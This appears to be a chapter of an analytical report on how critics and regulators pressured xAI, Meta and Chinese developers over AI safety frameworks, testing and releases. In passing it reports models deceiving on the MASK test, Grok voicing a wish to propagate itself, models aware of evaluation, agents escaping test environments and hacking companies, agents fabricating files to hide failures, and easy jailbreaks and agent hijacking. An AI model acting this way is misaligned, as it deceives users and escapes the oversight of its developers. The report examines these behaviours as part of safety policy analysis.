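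If Stein-Perlman was right about MASK, breaking the limit did little harm. It still gave outsiders useful information, because a company that ignores an easy limit after six days is unlikely to respect one that would block a major release. The Future of Life Institute later similarly found that xAI had no procedure connecting a broken threshold to the decision to release a model.

Critics knew about the breach only because xAI had started publishing cards. AI Lab Watch spotted it, and The Information reported it in the week that California's governor signed SB 53, a law that requires large developers to follow their own safety policies. Earlier pressure on xAI to publish had given critics the evidence for their next complaint, as similar pressure has in other industries. But the new complaint had no obvious effect. xAI didn't withdraw the model, and Stein-Perlman wrote that the company had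 not replied to his criticism of the framework.

In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) introduced a cheaper model that could skip its reasoning to save time. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for customers of its cloud service, puts the model's dishonesty rate at 47% with reasoning and 63% without. Under xAI's own limit of 50%, customers should not have been able to turn the reasoning off. Grok 4.1 followed in November, and its reasoning version scored 49%. It may be a coincidence that 47% and 49% are both just under the limit, or xAI may have worked on each model until it passed.

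### What the law changed

xAI published a new framework on December 30, 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. This time its motive is easy to identify, because near the beginning xAI declares that the document complies with the Californian law.

The law changed the substance of the framework in at least one place. In August xAI had focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It now used the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people. xAI also made named staff responsible for regularly auditing its compliance with the framework, and added a sentence about reviewing catastrophic risks before using a model widely inside the company. Stein-Perlman had criticised the August version for ignoring internal use, but given xAI's declaration, the law is the more likely reason for that addition.

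Much of the rest was the same, including the limit on lying. xAI repeated that its security could stop a motivated criminal group from stealing its models, a claim Stein-Perlman had called not credible. On the day xAI first made that claim, news broke that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. The next week Musk said that an engineer had taken xAI's entire codebase.

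Another Californian law made xAI describe its training data, which it had not done when asked. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* had scored xAI zero on disclosure of its public datasets, because the company provided no information on how it acquired data. xAI now gave a minimal description, confirming that it used public internet data, material from other companies and contractors, and data from its users, but it still didn't name its largest sources.

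### The scandal over sexual images

In early 2026, Grok produced nonconsensual sexual images of women and children for weeks, causing worldwide outrage. xAI had stopped it by February. Public anger, officials and advertisers may each have contributed, but arguments about safety frameworks almost certainly didn't.

xAI had had ample warning. Wiggers had mentioned back in May 2025 that Grok would reportedly undress photos of women when users asked. xAI had also told readers that it had safeguards against the worst of this. In the card for Grok Code Fast 1 it described filters that blocked requests involving child sexual exploitation, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) again lists child sexual abuse material among the things its filters covered. Those filters may never have applied to the image generator. But anyone who judged xAI by its cards would have been badly misled.

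The scandal brought a faster and more substantial response than any of the complaints about documents, but it would be a mistake for critics to wait for another. It drew that response because the victims were real people and anyone could see the pictures, which is not true of the harms these critics fear most. The repair was also narrow. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, says that the model could call xAI's image generator, but it contains no test of whether Grok would use it to make such pictures. In July xAI gave child safety its own section in a card and reported that Grok 4.5 had complied with none of the harmful requests.

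Staff were also leaving xAI. Two founders quit within 24 hours of each other in February, and CNN reported that half of the founders had now left. The company was merging with SpaceX, and people leave during a merger for many reasons, so the departures are weak evidence that critics had influenced anyone inside. The departures may have made xAI harder to influence, if some of those who left would have listened to critics.

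### More tests, then fewer limits

The Grok 4.20 card covered much more than the MASK testing in earlier cards. xAI had let unnamed outside testers look for deception and scheming in an early version of the model. It had also run an alignment audit, in which a program creates detailed situations that could lead a model to misbehave and counts how often it does. Grok acted against xAI's interests in 4% of the relevant tests, compared with 12% for Grok 4. But when an operator's instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated 32% of the time, twice as often as Grok 4. xAI also disclosed that Grok, when asked what it would do without any constraints, expressed a wish to modify and propagate itself.

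xAI had borrowed many of these methods from the companies whose staff had criticised it. It built its audit on Petri, a tool published by Anthropic researchers, and used Anthropic's test for sycophancy and OpenAI's test for manipulation. This is the kind of spillover that reduces the harm from displacement, and it happened even though xAI seems to have few safety staff.

The improvement in xAI's documents didn't last. On June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) replaced its framework with one that had no numerical limits, so outsiders lost the only numbers they could use to catch a violation. The company now promised to release a model only if it judged the risks acceptable, but didn't say what result would make them unacceptable. Much of the wording came from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, whose influence also lengthened the list of procedures. The new framework was stricter in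 some ways, since it committed xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year and to a security goal that takes state-sponsored attackers into account as well as criminals.

xAI still ran the test of lying. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) calls the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
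| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 (reasoning version) | November 2025 | 49% | 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67%, with new scoring | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9%, with new scoring | None |

The sudden drop in July came when xAI stopped counting an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. The correction is fair. One of Stein-Perlman's readers had raised the same problem in 2025, pointing out that a model playing a role knows it doesn't really work in a zoo's marketing department. But the last two scores can't be compared with the others, so the drop doesn't show that Grok had nearly stopped lying.

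Grok 4.5 would probably have passed the old limit, since Grok 4.20 had passed it comfortably under much the same scoring as before. xAI therefore had no obvious failure to hide when it dropped the limit. It may have agreed with its critics that the number was useless. It may also have wanted to make fewer promises that California could enforce, since by Gallagher's account each violation of a company's own policy could now cost it up to $1 million. That is a small sum for xAI, but a public finding that it had broken the law would be more embarrassing than a critical blog post. xAI didn't replace the limit with a better one. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that Grok scored below the framework's safety thresholds for biology, but the published framework gives no figures to check this against.

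xAI had also changed the purpose of the cards. In both July and August it wrote that their primary purpose was to detail what the model could do. It left out the alignment audit and spent most of the pages comparing Grok with its competitors at programming and office work. It promoted its safeguards as "non-intrusive" and boasted that it never quietly switches users to a weaker model. xAI seems to think some customers will choose Grok because it restricts them less than its rivals do, and complaints about weak safeguards may make Grok more appealing to those customers.

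An outside test shows how little the remaining safety figures can establish. xAI reported that only 0.73% of its jailbreak attempts on Grok 4.5 succeeded, but FAR.AI broke the model's safeguards for less than $300. The two results are compatible because xAI measured how often a large collection of known tricks worked, while an attacker needs only one reliable trick and can keep looking until he finds it.

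### xAI inside SpaceX

Critics also tried to reach xAI through investors in its new owner, SpaceX. As SpaceX prepared to file for a stock market listing, nonprofits including Encode and The Midas Project warned in a letter that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors viewed the combined company. WIRED reported that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, had co-founded one of the organisations behind the letter. The letter gave investors a financial reason to care about xAI's conduct, but Musk controls the votes, and xAI is now a small part of a company worth over $1 trillion.

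In July the Future of Life Institute moved xAI from fourth place to seventh in its AI Safety Index and gave it a failing grade. The evidence cutoff was June 3, so the reviewers could consider the April card but not the new framework. The institute listed no progress at xAI. It recommended that the company tie its thresholds to release decisions, but four weeks after the cutoff xAI no longer had any numerical thresholds.

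The institute had also complained that xAI published nothing on whether its models could automate AI research, which matters to people who fear that AI will start improving itself too fast for anyone to control. xAI did report such a test in July, in which it gave Grok 4.5 tasks that its engineers face, such as debugging its training systems. But it presented the result as a selling point, under the heading "R&D Enablement", where a higher score is better, and set no level at which the ability would make a model too dangerous to release.

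By December 2026, officials had achieved more than the critics. Under its accord with the White House, SpaceX has until the end of the month to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. A team that exists only to satisfy the accord might be small and powerless, but it would give critics people inside the company whose job is to listen to them, which xAI has seemed to lack.

### Whether the paperwork matters

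Some people who fear AI think this history focuses on the wrong thing. In an online discussion of xAI's record in 2025, one participant argued that the regulation the company was asking for mattered more. On this view, nothing an AI company is likely to do could make it safe to build a system much smarter than people, so frameworks and test results are mostly a distraction, and some mislead the public into thinking that somebody has the danger under control. A company should instead be judged by whether it speaks openly about catastrophe and supports rules that could stop everyone. Musk, who has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and campaigned for stricter regulation, looked better by this standard than by any scorecard, although the participant thought he had recently changed his position.

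Another participant replied that a company's own preparations would make more difference than its lobbying, because one more company's lobbying is unlikely to change the law. Outsiders can learn something even from a poor framework. If a company misreads its own tests today, or has no idea what it would do about a deceptive model, it will probably do no better when the stakes are higher. The underlying disagreement between the two was about whether any preparation could work. Someone who thinks no preparation can work has little reason to care about xAI's dishonesty scores. But both thought it counted against xAI that it had promised an update within three months and not delivered it.

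Musk's position on regulation is hard to judge. He supported Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, and SpaceX joined the White House accord, but supporting a slowdown in general doesn't commit him to backing any particular law. The Future of Life Institute also found that the reassuring public statements by xAI's leaders didn't match the company's commercial conduct or its position on legislation.

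This suggests that critics could ask Musk to endorse a specific bill that would bind xAI. So far they have mostly asked the company for documents, and it has learned to produce them. Musk could endorse a bill in a single post, without a safety team or a change to any model, and the public could see immediately whether he had.

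## Meta and the dismissal of catastrophic risk

Elon Musk agrees with his critics that AI could end in catastrophe, but Meta's leaders long rejected the idea. In a 2017 Facebook broadcast, Mark Zuckerberg said people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, who founded the company's AI research laboratory and was its chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, argued for years that the fear was based on a mistake. This was one reason Scott Alexander dreaded Facebook taking the lead from companies that worried more about the risk.

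### LeCun's arguments

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks, so critics couldn't dismiss him as uninformed. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". In their view, people seek power because they evolved as social animals competing for status, and a machine without that history would have only the goals its designers gave it.

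He also thought dangerous AI was far off. Language models learn mostly from text, and in his view they understand the physical world less well than a house cat and cannot really plan. He argued that human-level AI would need a different design, so regulating it now would be like regulating jet airliners in 1925. Once engineers had the design, they could build limits into the machine's objectives, test it on a small scale and correct their mistakes.

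His case for open models rested on a different danger, that a few companies would control AI. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would shut out open competitors. If they succeeded, he wrote on X, "a small number of companies will control AI". He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and didn't think a handful of companies should own them all. A reader can accept this argument and still think he was wrong to dismiss catastrophic risk.

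### Russell's reply

The most useful reply came from Stuart Russell, in a long Facebook exchange about the 2019 article. He argued that a machine can be dangerous without a drive to dominate. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it can disable a person who might switch it off. Disabling that person makes the coffee more likely to arrive, so a sufficiently capable planner will do it. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so researchers expect very different goals to produce the same dangerous behaviour.

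LeCun answered that this could happen only if people clever enough to build such a machine were foolish enough to give it a goal without safeguards. He said designers could always add to the objective when they saw bad behaviour, and pointed out that Facebook had stopped trying to maximise clicks. Russell thought the example proved his own point. Facebook had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, yet capable engineers had put it into a system used by billions of people.

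LeCun and Russell both accepted that a badly chosen goal is dangerous, but they disagreed about whether people would correct it in time. Russell feared a machine that could resist correction, which Facebook's system couldn't do. The disagreement continued at the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, where LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell faced Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. The audience moved slightly towards LeCun's side, although most still thought AI posed an existential threat.

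Events since then have mostly supported Russell's view of how trouble starts. OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in 2026, though nobody had given them a wish to dominate. But no catastrophe followed, and OpenAI paused some training to investigate, which is the kind of correction LeCun expected. His view of language models has held up less well. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had made advances on ten major open mathematical problems. LeCun may still be right that understanding the physical world requires another design, but that no longer shows that dangerous abilities are far away.

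LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is pursuing that other design. His view of the risks hadn't softened by the time he left. In November 2025, when Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a largely automated spying campaign, he told an alarmed American senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture".

### Zuckerberg's new theory of safety

Zuckerberg has moved further. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", VentureBeat reported. On August 10, 2026, he published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, with a section on existential risk. He still complained that the discussion was "so filled with doom", but listed keeping humanity in control of superintelligence among the concerns Meta was working on. He told Axios in *Zuckerberg* (2026) that he worried more about centralisation than any of the specific risks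 other people discuss.

His answer to nearly every danger is to give everyone the same powerful AI. He argues that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win unjust cases, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do now. Likewise, one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, people would fix the world's software. He also argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things, and that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

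The essay's argument about concentrated power is serious, and many people who fear AI share the concern, though the newsletter Platformer called the essay "facile" and "self-serving". The argument works less well for biology, because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even after AI has helped to design it, whereas a software company can send out a fix overnight. Zuckerberg concedes that history offers little guidance here and says companies should adjust if harmful examples begin to appear, but by then a company that had released its model's weights could not take them back.

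Zuckerberg also notices a difficulty with his own theory. Once AI can improve itself, labs will fall behind unless they devote substantial computing power to this, but a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity and then outweigh everyone else combined. His remedy is to build so much computing capacity that most of it can still serve people's own goals.

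On his own figure, this isn't enough. Suppose a self-improving system runs on 5% of the world's computing power and is 100 times as efficient as the rest. Its share of the effective total is

(5 × 100) / (5 × 100 + 95) = 84%.

To stay below half, it would have to run on less than 1%. Zuckerberg could reply that labs would share the improvement with everyone's personal agents. But safety would then depend on how quickly they shared it, and the system with the improvement might be able to stop them.

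### Pressing a company that doesn't share the fear

Critics can quote Anthropic's own warnings when it weakens a safeguard, but a company that considers the danger imaginary doesn't contradict itself when it releases a powerful model after little testing. Zuckerberg even accuses his rivals of hypocrisy, writing that he doesn't understand why people who expect AI to make humanity largely irrelevant would "rush to build that future".

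Critics of Meta therefore needed evidence of a problem that didn't rely on the company's own beliefs, and its open models made this unusually easy to get. In 2023, researchers working with Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A team that included the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt then ran an exercise in which participants pretended they wanted to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, using both the ordinary model and one altered in this way. The altered model gave some of them nearly all the key information they needed. But the team had no comparison group using only a search engine, so the exercise couldn't show how much the model had added.

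That September, Holly Elmore led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office against what the protesters called "irreversible proliferation". Meta still released the weights of Llama 3 the next year. The demonstrations identified a weakness that Meta now tests for before an open release, which is that attackers can retrain the model. They may not have caused this change, but Meta could accept their concern without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

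Scandals over children got a quicker response. In August 2025, Reuters revealed internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A senator opened an investigation, and within weeks Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers. As with Grok's sexual images, the harm was easy to understand and the fix was narrow. The scandal gave parents and officials a reason to distrust Meta but did little to keep terrorists from misusing its models.

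Critics of Meta have had less help from employees. Few signers of the July 2026 letter worked there, and people who speak out after leaving can face legal action. When Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a critical memoir in 2025, Meta used a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement to obtain an arbitrator's order that stopped her from promoting it.

By 2026, Zuckerberg had written in his essay that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He also promised Meta's board the power to approve the criteria for safe releases and check each release against them. He has enough votes to choose the board, but outsiders can still ask whether it has approved any criteria or refused a release.

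### Two versions of the safety framework

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025 and explicitly tied it to the promises it had made in Seoul. The framework covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control, as METR's comparison shows. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated April 7, 2026.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
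|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main test of a dangerous model | It would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | It could "substantially contribute" to one |
| Action at "high" risk | Do not release | Deploy only with sufficient safeguards |
| Action at "critical" risk | Stop | Develop only with sufficient safeguards |

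The new test is stricter, because a model can contribute substantially to an attack even if other models could do the same. The required action sounds weaker, but the difference may be small in practice. Meta had promised to stop development only if it couldn't reduce the risk, and it still says it will continue only after it has put safeguards in place and checked that they work. But it no longer uses the word "stop", and its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model for deployment.

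Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and can't feasibly regain that ability. It looks for the failure of two safeguards that would help prevent a catastrophe, rather than trying to predict the catastrophe itself: evaluating a model before release and monitoring it afterwards. Evaluation could fail if AI development outpaced testing or if a model behaved well only during tests. Monitoring could fail if a model disabled its monitors or learned to evade them.

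Meta tests its models in two stages. It first checks for fairly simple abilities, such as completing programming tasks that take a professional at least two hours, or secretly carrying out a second task alongside the assigned one. A model that passes any of these checks faces harder ones, such as whether it can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta, or recognise a test and change its behaviour without being caught. A model that does well enough on these to contribute substantially to one of the dangers needs further analysis and, before release, safeguards.

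This addresses loss of control more directly than xAI's reliance on MASK, a test of lying. Meta uses MASK too, and its example criteria are a score of at least 40% on it and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. These limits are about as lenient as the one xAI dropped. Meta also leaves out some of the most feared possibilities, such as a model copying itself to other computers, because it considers the methods for assessing them too immature.

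Meta released Muse Spark, its first model under the new framework, the next day. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) said tests confirmed that the model lacked the autonomy needed to pose loss-of-control risks. Meta published the evidence in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which also disclosed that Apollo Research had found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had ever observed. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. It makes reassuring results less reliable, and Meta's framework lists it among the abilities that could lead to loss of control.

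By early August, a later version had escaped its testers' intended limits. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) noted that the essay appeared only days after news that a Meta model had hacked another company. The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and placed the main fault with a supplier that had left test environments online with safeguards disabled. Three labs suffered breaches through the same supplier within a fortnight. The incident was a poor test of whether Meta's model was more dangerous than its competitors', but it showed that containment was already a practical problem.

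### Keeping the strongest models closed

Meta had built its reputation in AI by giving its models away. In July 2025, Zuckerberg said the company needed to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025). Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model the following April. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the release as a bid to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers.

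Meta then partly reversed itself. In August 2026, it opened the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg presented open models as essential to challenging the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. On October 15, Meta released the weights of version 1.2, which has 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). By then it had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's Chief AI Officer, had cited security and performance as reasons.

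Safety and profit both give Meta a reason to hold back its best model and release an older one. But if a rival gives away a comparable model, a company worried mainly about competition would follow, while one worried mainly about adding to the danger might still refuse. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the frontier with open weights that summer, and Meta returned to open release soon afterwards. This favours the commercial explanation, although Meta could argue that withholding its model would no longer have protected anyone.

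### Why Meta's safety grade improved

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Its old score of 1.10 would also have put it fourth, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below that. The increase in Meta's score to 1.32 is more interesting than its change in rank, since no other company graded in both editions improved its score.

Some of the gain may reflect better disclosure. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Meta was the only American company in the index that hadn't answered the institute's survey. Meta answered the next one, while xAI stopped answering and fell. The institute also credited Meta with a more detailed framework and with paying outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to catastrophe. The institute's reviewers counted the loss-of-control provisions among the industry's constructive attempts but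 judged those attempts "entirely inadequate". Meta still got an F for existential safety.

They also objected that "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and other suppression of dissent undermined Meta's whistleblowing policy, which they considered reasonable on paper. In its new framework, Meta promises confidential reporting and protection from retaliation. However, every report ultimately goes to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who may have made the decision the employee is complaining about.

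Approaching legal deadlines explain much of what was new in the framework. California's SB 53, in force since January, counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also requires a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously and receive updates, and makes large developers send summaries of risks from internal use to the state. Meta's second version covers loss of control, uses the 10²⁶ figure, includes such a channel and commits Meta to sending summaries to the "relevant authorities", which is too close a match to be a coincidence. European law may have added to the pressure, even though Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

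The law let Meta choose its own tests, and its new leaders seem to have influenced the choice. In 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI to hire Wang and the best people from Scale's safety and evaluation team, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). Scale had helped to create MASK. It also helped to build PropensityBench, which Meta used on Muse Spark, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. In March 2025, before he joined Meta, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. It treats loss of control as a threat to national security. LeCun's departure removed the most prominent opponent of that view, but the new staff had arrived months earlier.

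Commercial strategy explains the release policy better than it explains the safety reports. Business customers may want such reports, and Meta published another in July when it first offered Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers. But the first report accompanied a model that the public could use only through Meta's own products, so sales to businesses can't be the only reason Meta publishes them.

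Of the possible influences on Meta, direct criticism has the least evidence behind it. Critics wanted firmer promises to stop, but Meta removed the word "stop". Its decision to answer the survey is the most likely concession to them, and it required little of the company. Critics may have had more influence indirectly. The advocacy group Encode, whose founder, Sneha Revanur, later sat on the institute's review panel, co-sponsored SB 53. Critics thus helped to pass a law that made Meta plan for AI escaping control, even though they had not persuaded its leaders that this might happen.

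## DeepSeek and other developers outside Western critics' reach

Persuasion and California law, the two approaches critics tried with Meta, don't work well on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, the three Chinese developers in the AI Safety Index. These companies rarely answer Western critics, and the Chinese government writes most of the rules they follow.

### The missing channels

What critics most lack at developers like DeepSeek is sympathetic employees. Many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI know their critics socially, and some have said publicly that the critics are right. Almost everyone who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI worked at the big American developers. According to a Reuters investigation, carried in AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), Chinese developers had not faced the same public scrutiny as American ones, or the same calls for a slowdown from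 whistleblowers and senior executives.

Bad news is also less likely to come out. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Reuters that accidents at Chinese companies might not become public. Critics could use the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents only because they knew about it.

Courts offer critics little help against DeepSeek. People who blame ChatGPT for a death can sue OpenAI in California, where it is based. Someone who brought a similar case against DeepSeek might have to prove that it was responsible for a copy of its model running on someone else's computer. Even if they won, they would have trouble collecting from a company in Hangzhou.

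These developers often give critics no reply to argue with. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and their Chinese competitor Moonshot all ignored Reuters' questions. Western companies are sometimes silent too. When the Future of Life Institute published its winter grades, The Independent's *'Most harmful' AI revealed in new safety study* included comments from OpenAI and Google but none from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI or Anthropic. But Anthropic's staff, unlike the Chinese companies', would probably read the article and argue about it.

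### What the three companies have done

| | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework by June 2026 | None | None | None, though it promised one in Seoul |
| Reply to the institute's 2026 survey | No | No | Yes |
| Grade for risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Grade for current harms | D- | C- | C- |
| Grade for existential safety | F | F | F |
| Progress the institute noted | None | Fuller disclosure of misaligned behaviour than its peers | More transparency than its Chinese peers; some capacity to respond to incidents |

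The Future of Life Institute advised all three companies to publish a framework and a whistleblowing policy, and to stop leaving the largest risks to the state. It wrote that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. It also thought the companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership.

That second remark is partly to the regulators' credit. Alibaba and Z.ai did better on current harms than Meta, which got a D-, and xAI, which got an F. This domain covers harmful answers, privacy and watermarks on AI-made content, all of which Chinese law addresses. The Chinese companies failed on catastrophic risks, where the state has asked much less of them.

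In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by a national industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, be more open about their models and test them for dangers. These commitments are vaguer than the Seoul text and include no promise to pause, but critics can still ask DeepSeek who is on its safety team.

Z.ai has shown that it will sometimes hold back a product. It delayed its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks for extra safety testing before releasing it in August 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The security firm Irregular then tested the model on 13 multi-stage simulated cyberattacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and refused none of the offensive tasks.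 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Irregular's results support their finding. The delay may have fixed other problems, but it evidently didn't produce safeguards that could stop an attacker.

### Tests of DeepSeek's models

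DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania soon sent it 50 prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 blocked none of them, while other leading models showed at least partial resistance. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but a model that blocked 6% of such prompts would have less than a 5% chance of blocking none of the 50.

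The American government ran a larger test that September. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes two large gaps in security:

- With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
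- Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to DeepSeek. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using the developer's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. It can't have done this with OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Opus 4, because those companies keep the weights secret. So it probably compared a DeepSeek model running without external filters with American models protected by their makers' filters. DeepSeek's own website may refuse more requests. But the downloadable version is the one that matters for judging misuse, because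 attackers can run it without the website's protections.

Researchers based mostly in China have found problems too. In March 2026 a team from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had AI agents compete for a simulated business contract. According to *跟美國模型一起學壞？* (黃, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, agents running on a DeepSeek model made at least one false claim about their abilities in 84% of runs, compared with 88% for Alibaba's and Moonshot's models. When the agents bid again after learning from earlier rounds, deception rates rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models behaved similarly, so this test gives no reason to single out China.

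DeepSeek has disclosed more about safety since it released R1, and *Nature* deserves much of the credit. The paper that accompanied the release barely covered safety. When DeepSeek submitted a version to *Nature*, the referees complained about the missing safety tests, according to an editorial in the journal. DeepSeek then added a section that evaluated R1's safety and compared it with its rivals. The referees had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to be published, and few campaigners have anything similar to offer. But *Nature* published the paper eight months after the model's public release, and a company that doesn't care about academic prestige can skip the journals. The added section also didn't lead to a safety framework.

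### Regulators and researchers in China

Chinese officials have more power over these companies than any Western critic does. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should check at least 1,000 answers to test questions, and at least 90% should be acceptable. Content that violates "core socialist values" is high on the standard's list of what is unacceptable. The standard also tells developers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for those dangers.

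These rules cover services offered to the public in China, so they don't require DeepSeek to make its weights safe for people who download them abroad. The political training seems to affect the models those people get anyway, since NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. If the Chinese government demanded resistance to jailbreaks as firmly, the downloaded models might also be somewhat harder to jailbreak, although users could remove that protection.

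Some officials do talk about the danger these critics fear most. On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, said recent escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks", AsiaOne reported. She didn't name the companies.

Western critics could do the most here by helping Chinese researchers, who can raise AI safety with officials without seeming to be part of a foreign campaign. Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, already sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Hong Kong university have shown that agents sometimes fabricate files to hide a failed task. Western researchers can publish tests that Chinese researchers can run on any model. A loud campaign from abroad might make the Chinese researchers' work harder if Beijing came to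 see AI safety as an American cause.

### Foreign regulators and hosting companies

DeepSeek does respond when a government controls something it wants. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had the DeepSeek app removed from the country's app stores while it examined how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned in April. The change was narrow and concerned the app, which a regulator can block, rather than the model weights.

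Western critics can more easily reach companies that host models. Microsoft offered R1 through its cloud service within days of the release and said it had tested the model for safety first. Critics can ask hosts such as Microsoft to put filters around a model, warn customers about it or decline to offer it, and the hosts' business customers might support those requests. But a determined user can get the weights elsewhere, for instance from Alibaba's ModelScope, so pressure on hosts protects ordinary customers better than it stops attackers.

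### After the weights are public

Even if DeepSeek agreed with every criticism of R1, it could not withdraw the model, because other people have already downloaded the weights. A corrected version would reach only those who choose to install it, and criminals have no reason to do so. Attackers can also remove the safeguards cheaply, as with Meta's Llama 2. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing them from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

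The committee also cites public reports that an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in autumn 2026 using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek had no account to suspend.

Critics of an open-weight developer need to persuade it before it releases a model. They can ask for outside testing, or ask the company to offer a dangerous model only through its own service, where it can still block users. Criticism after a release can improve the next model, which has some value because companies replace their models so often, and can warn businesses that use the current one.

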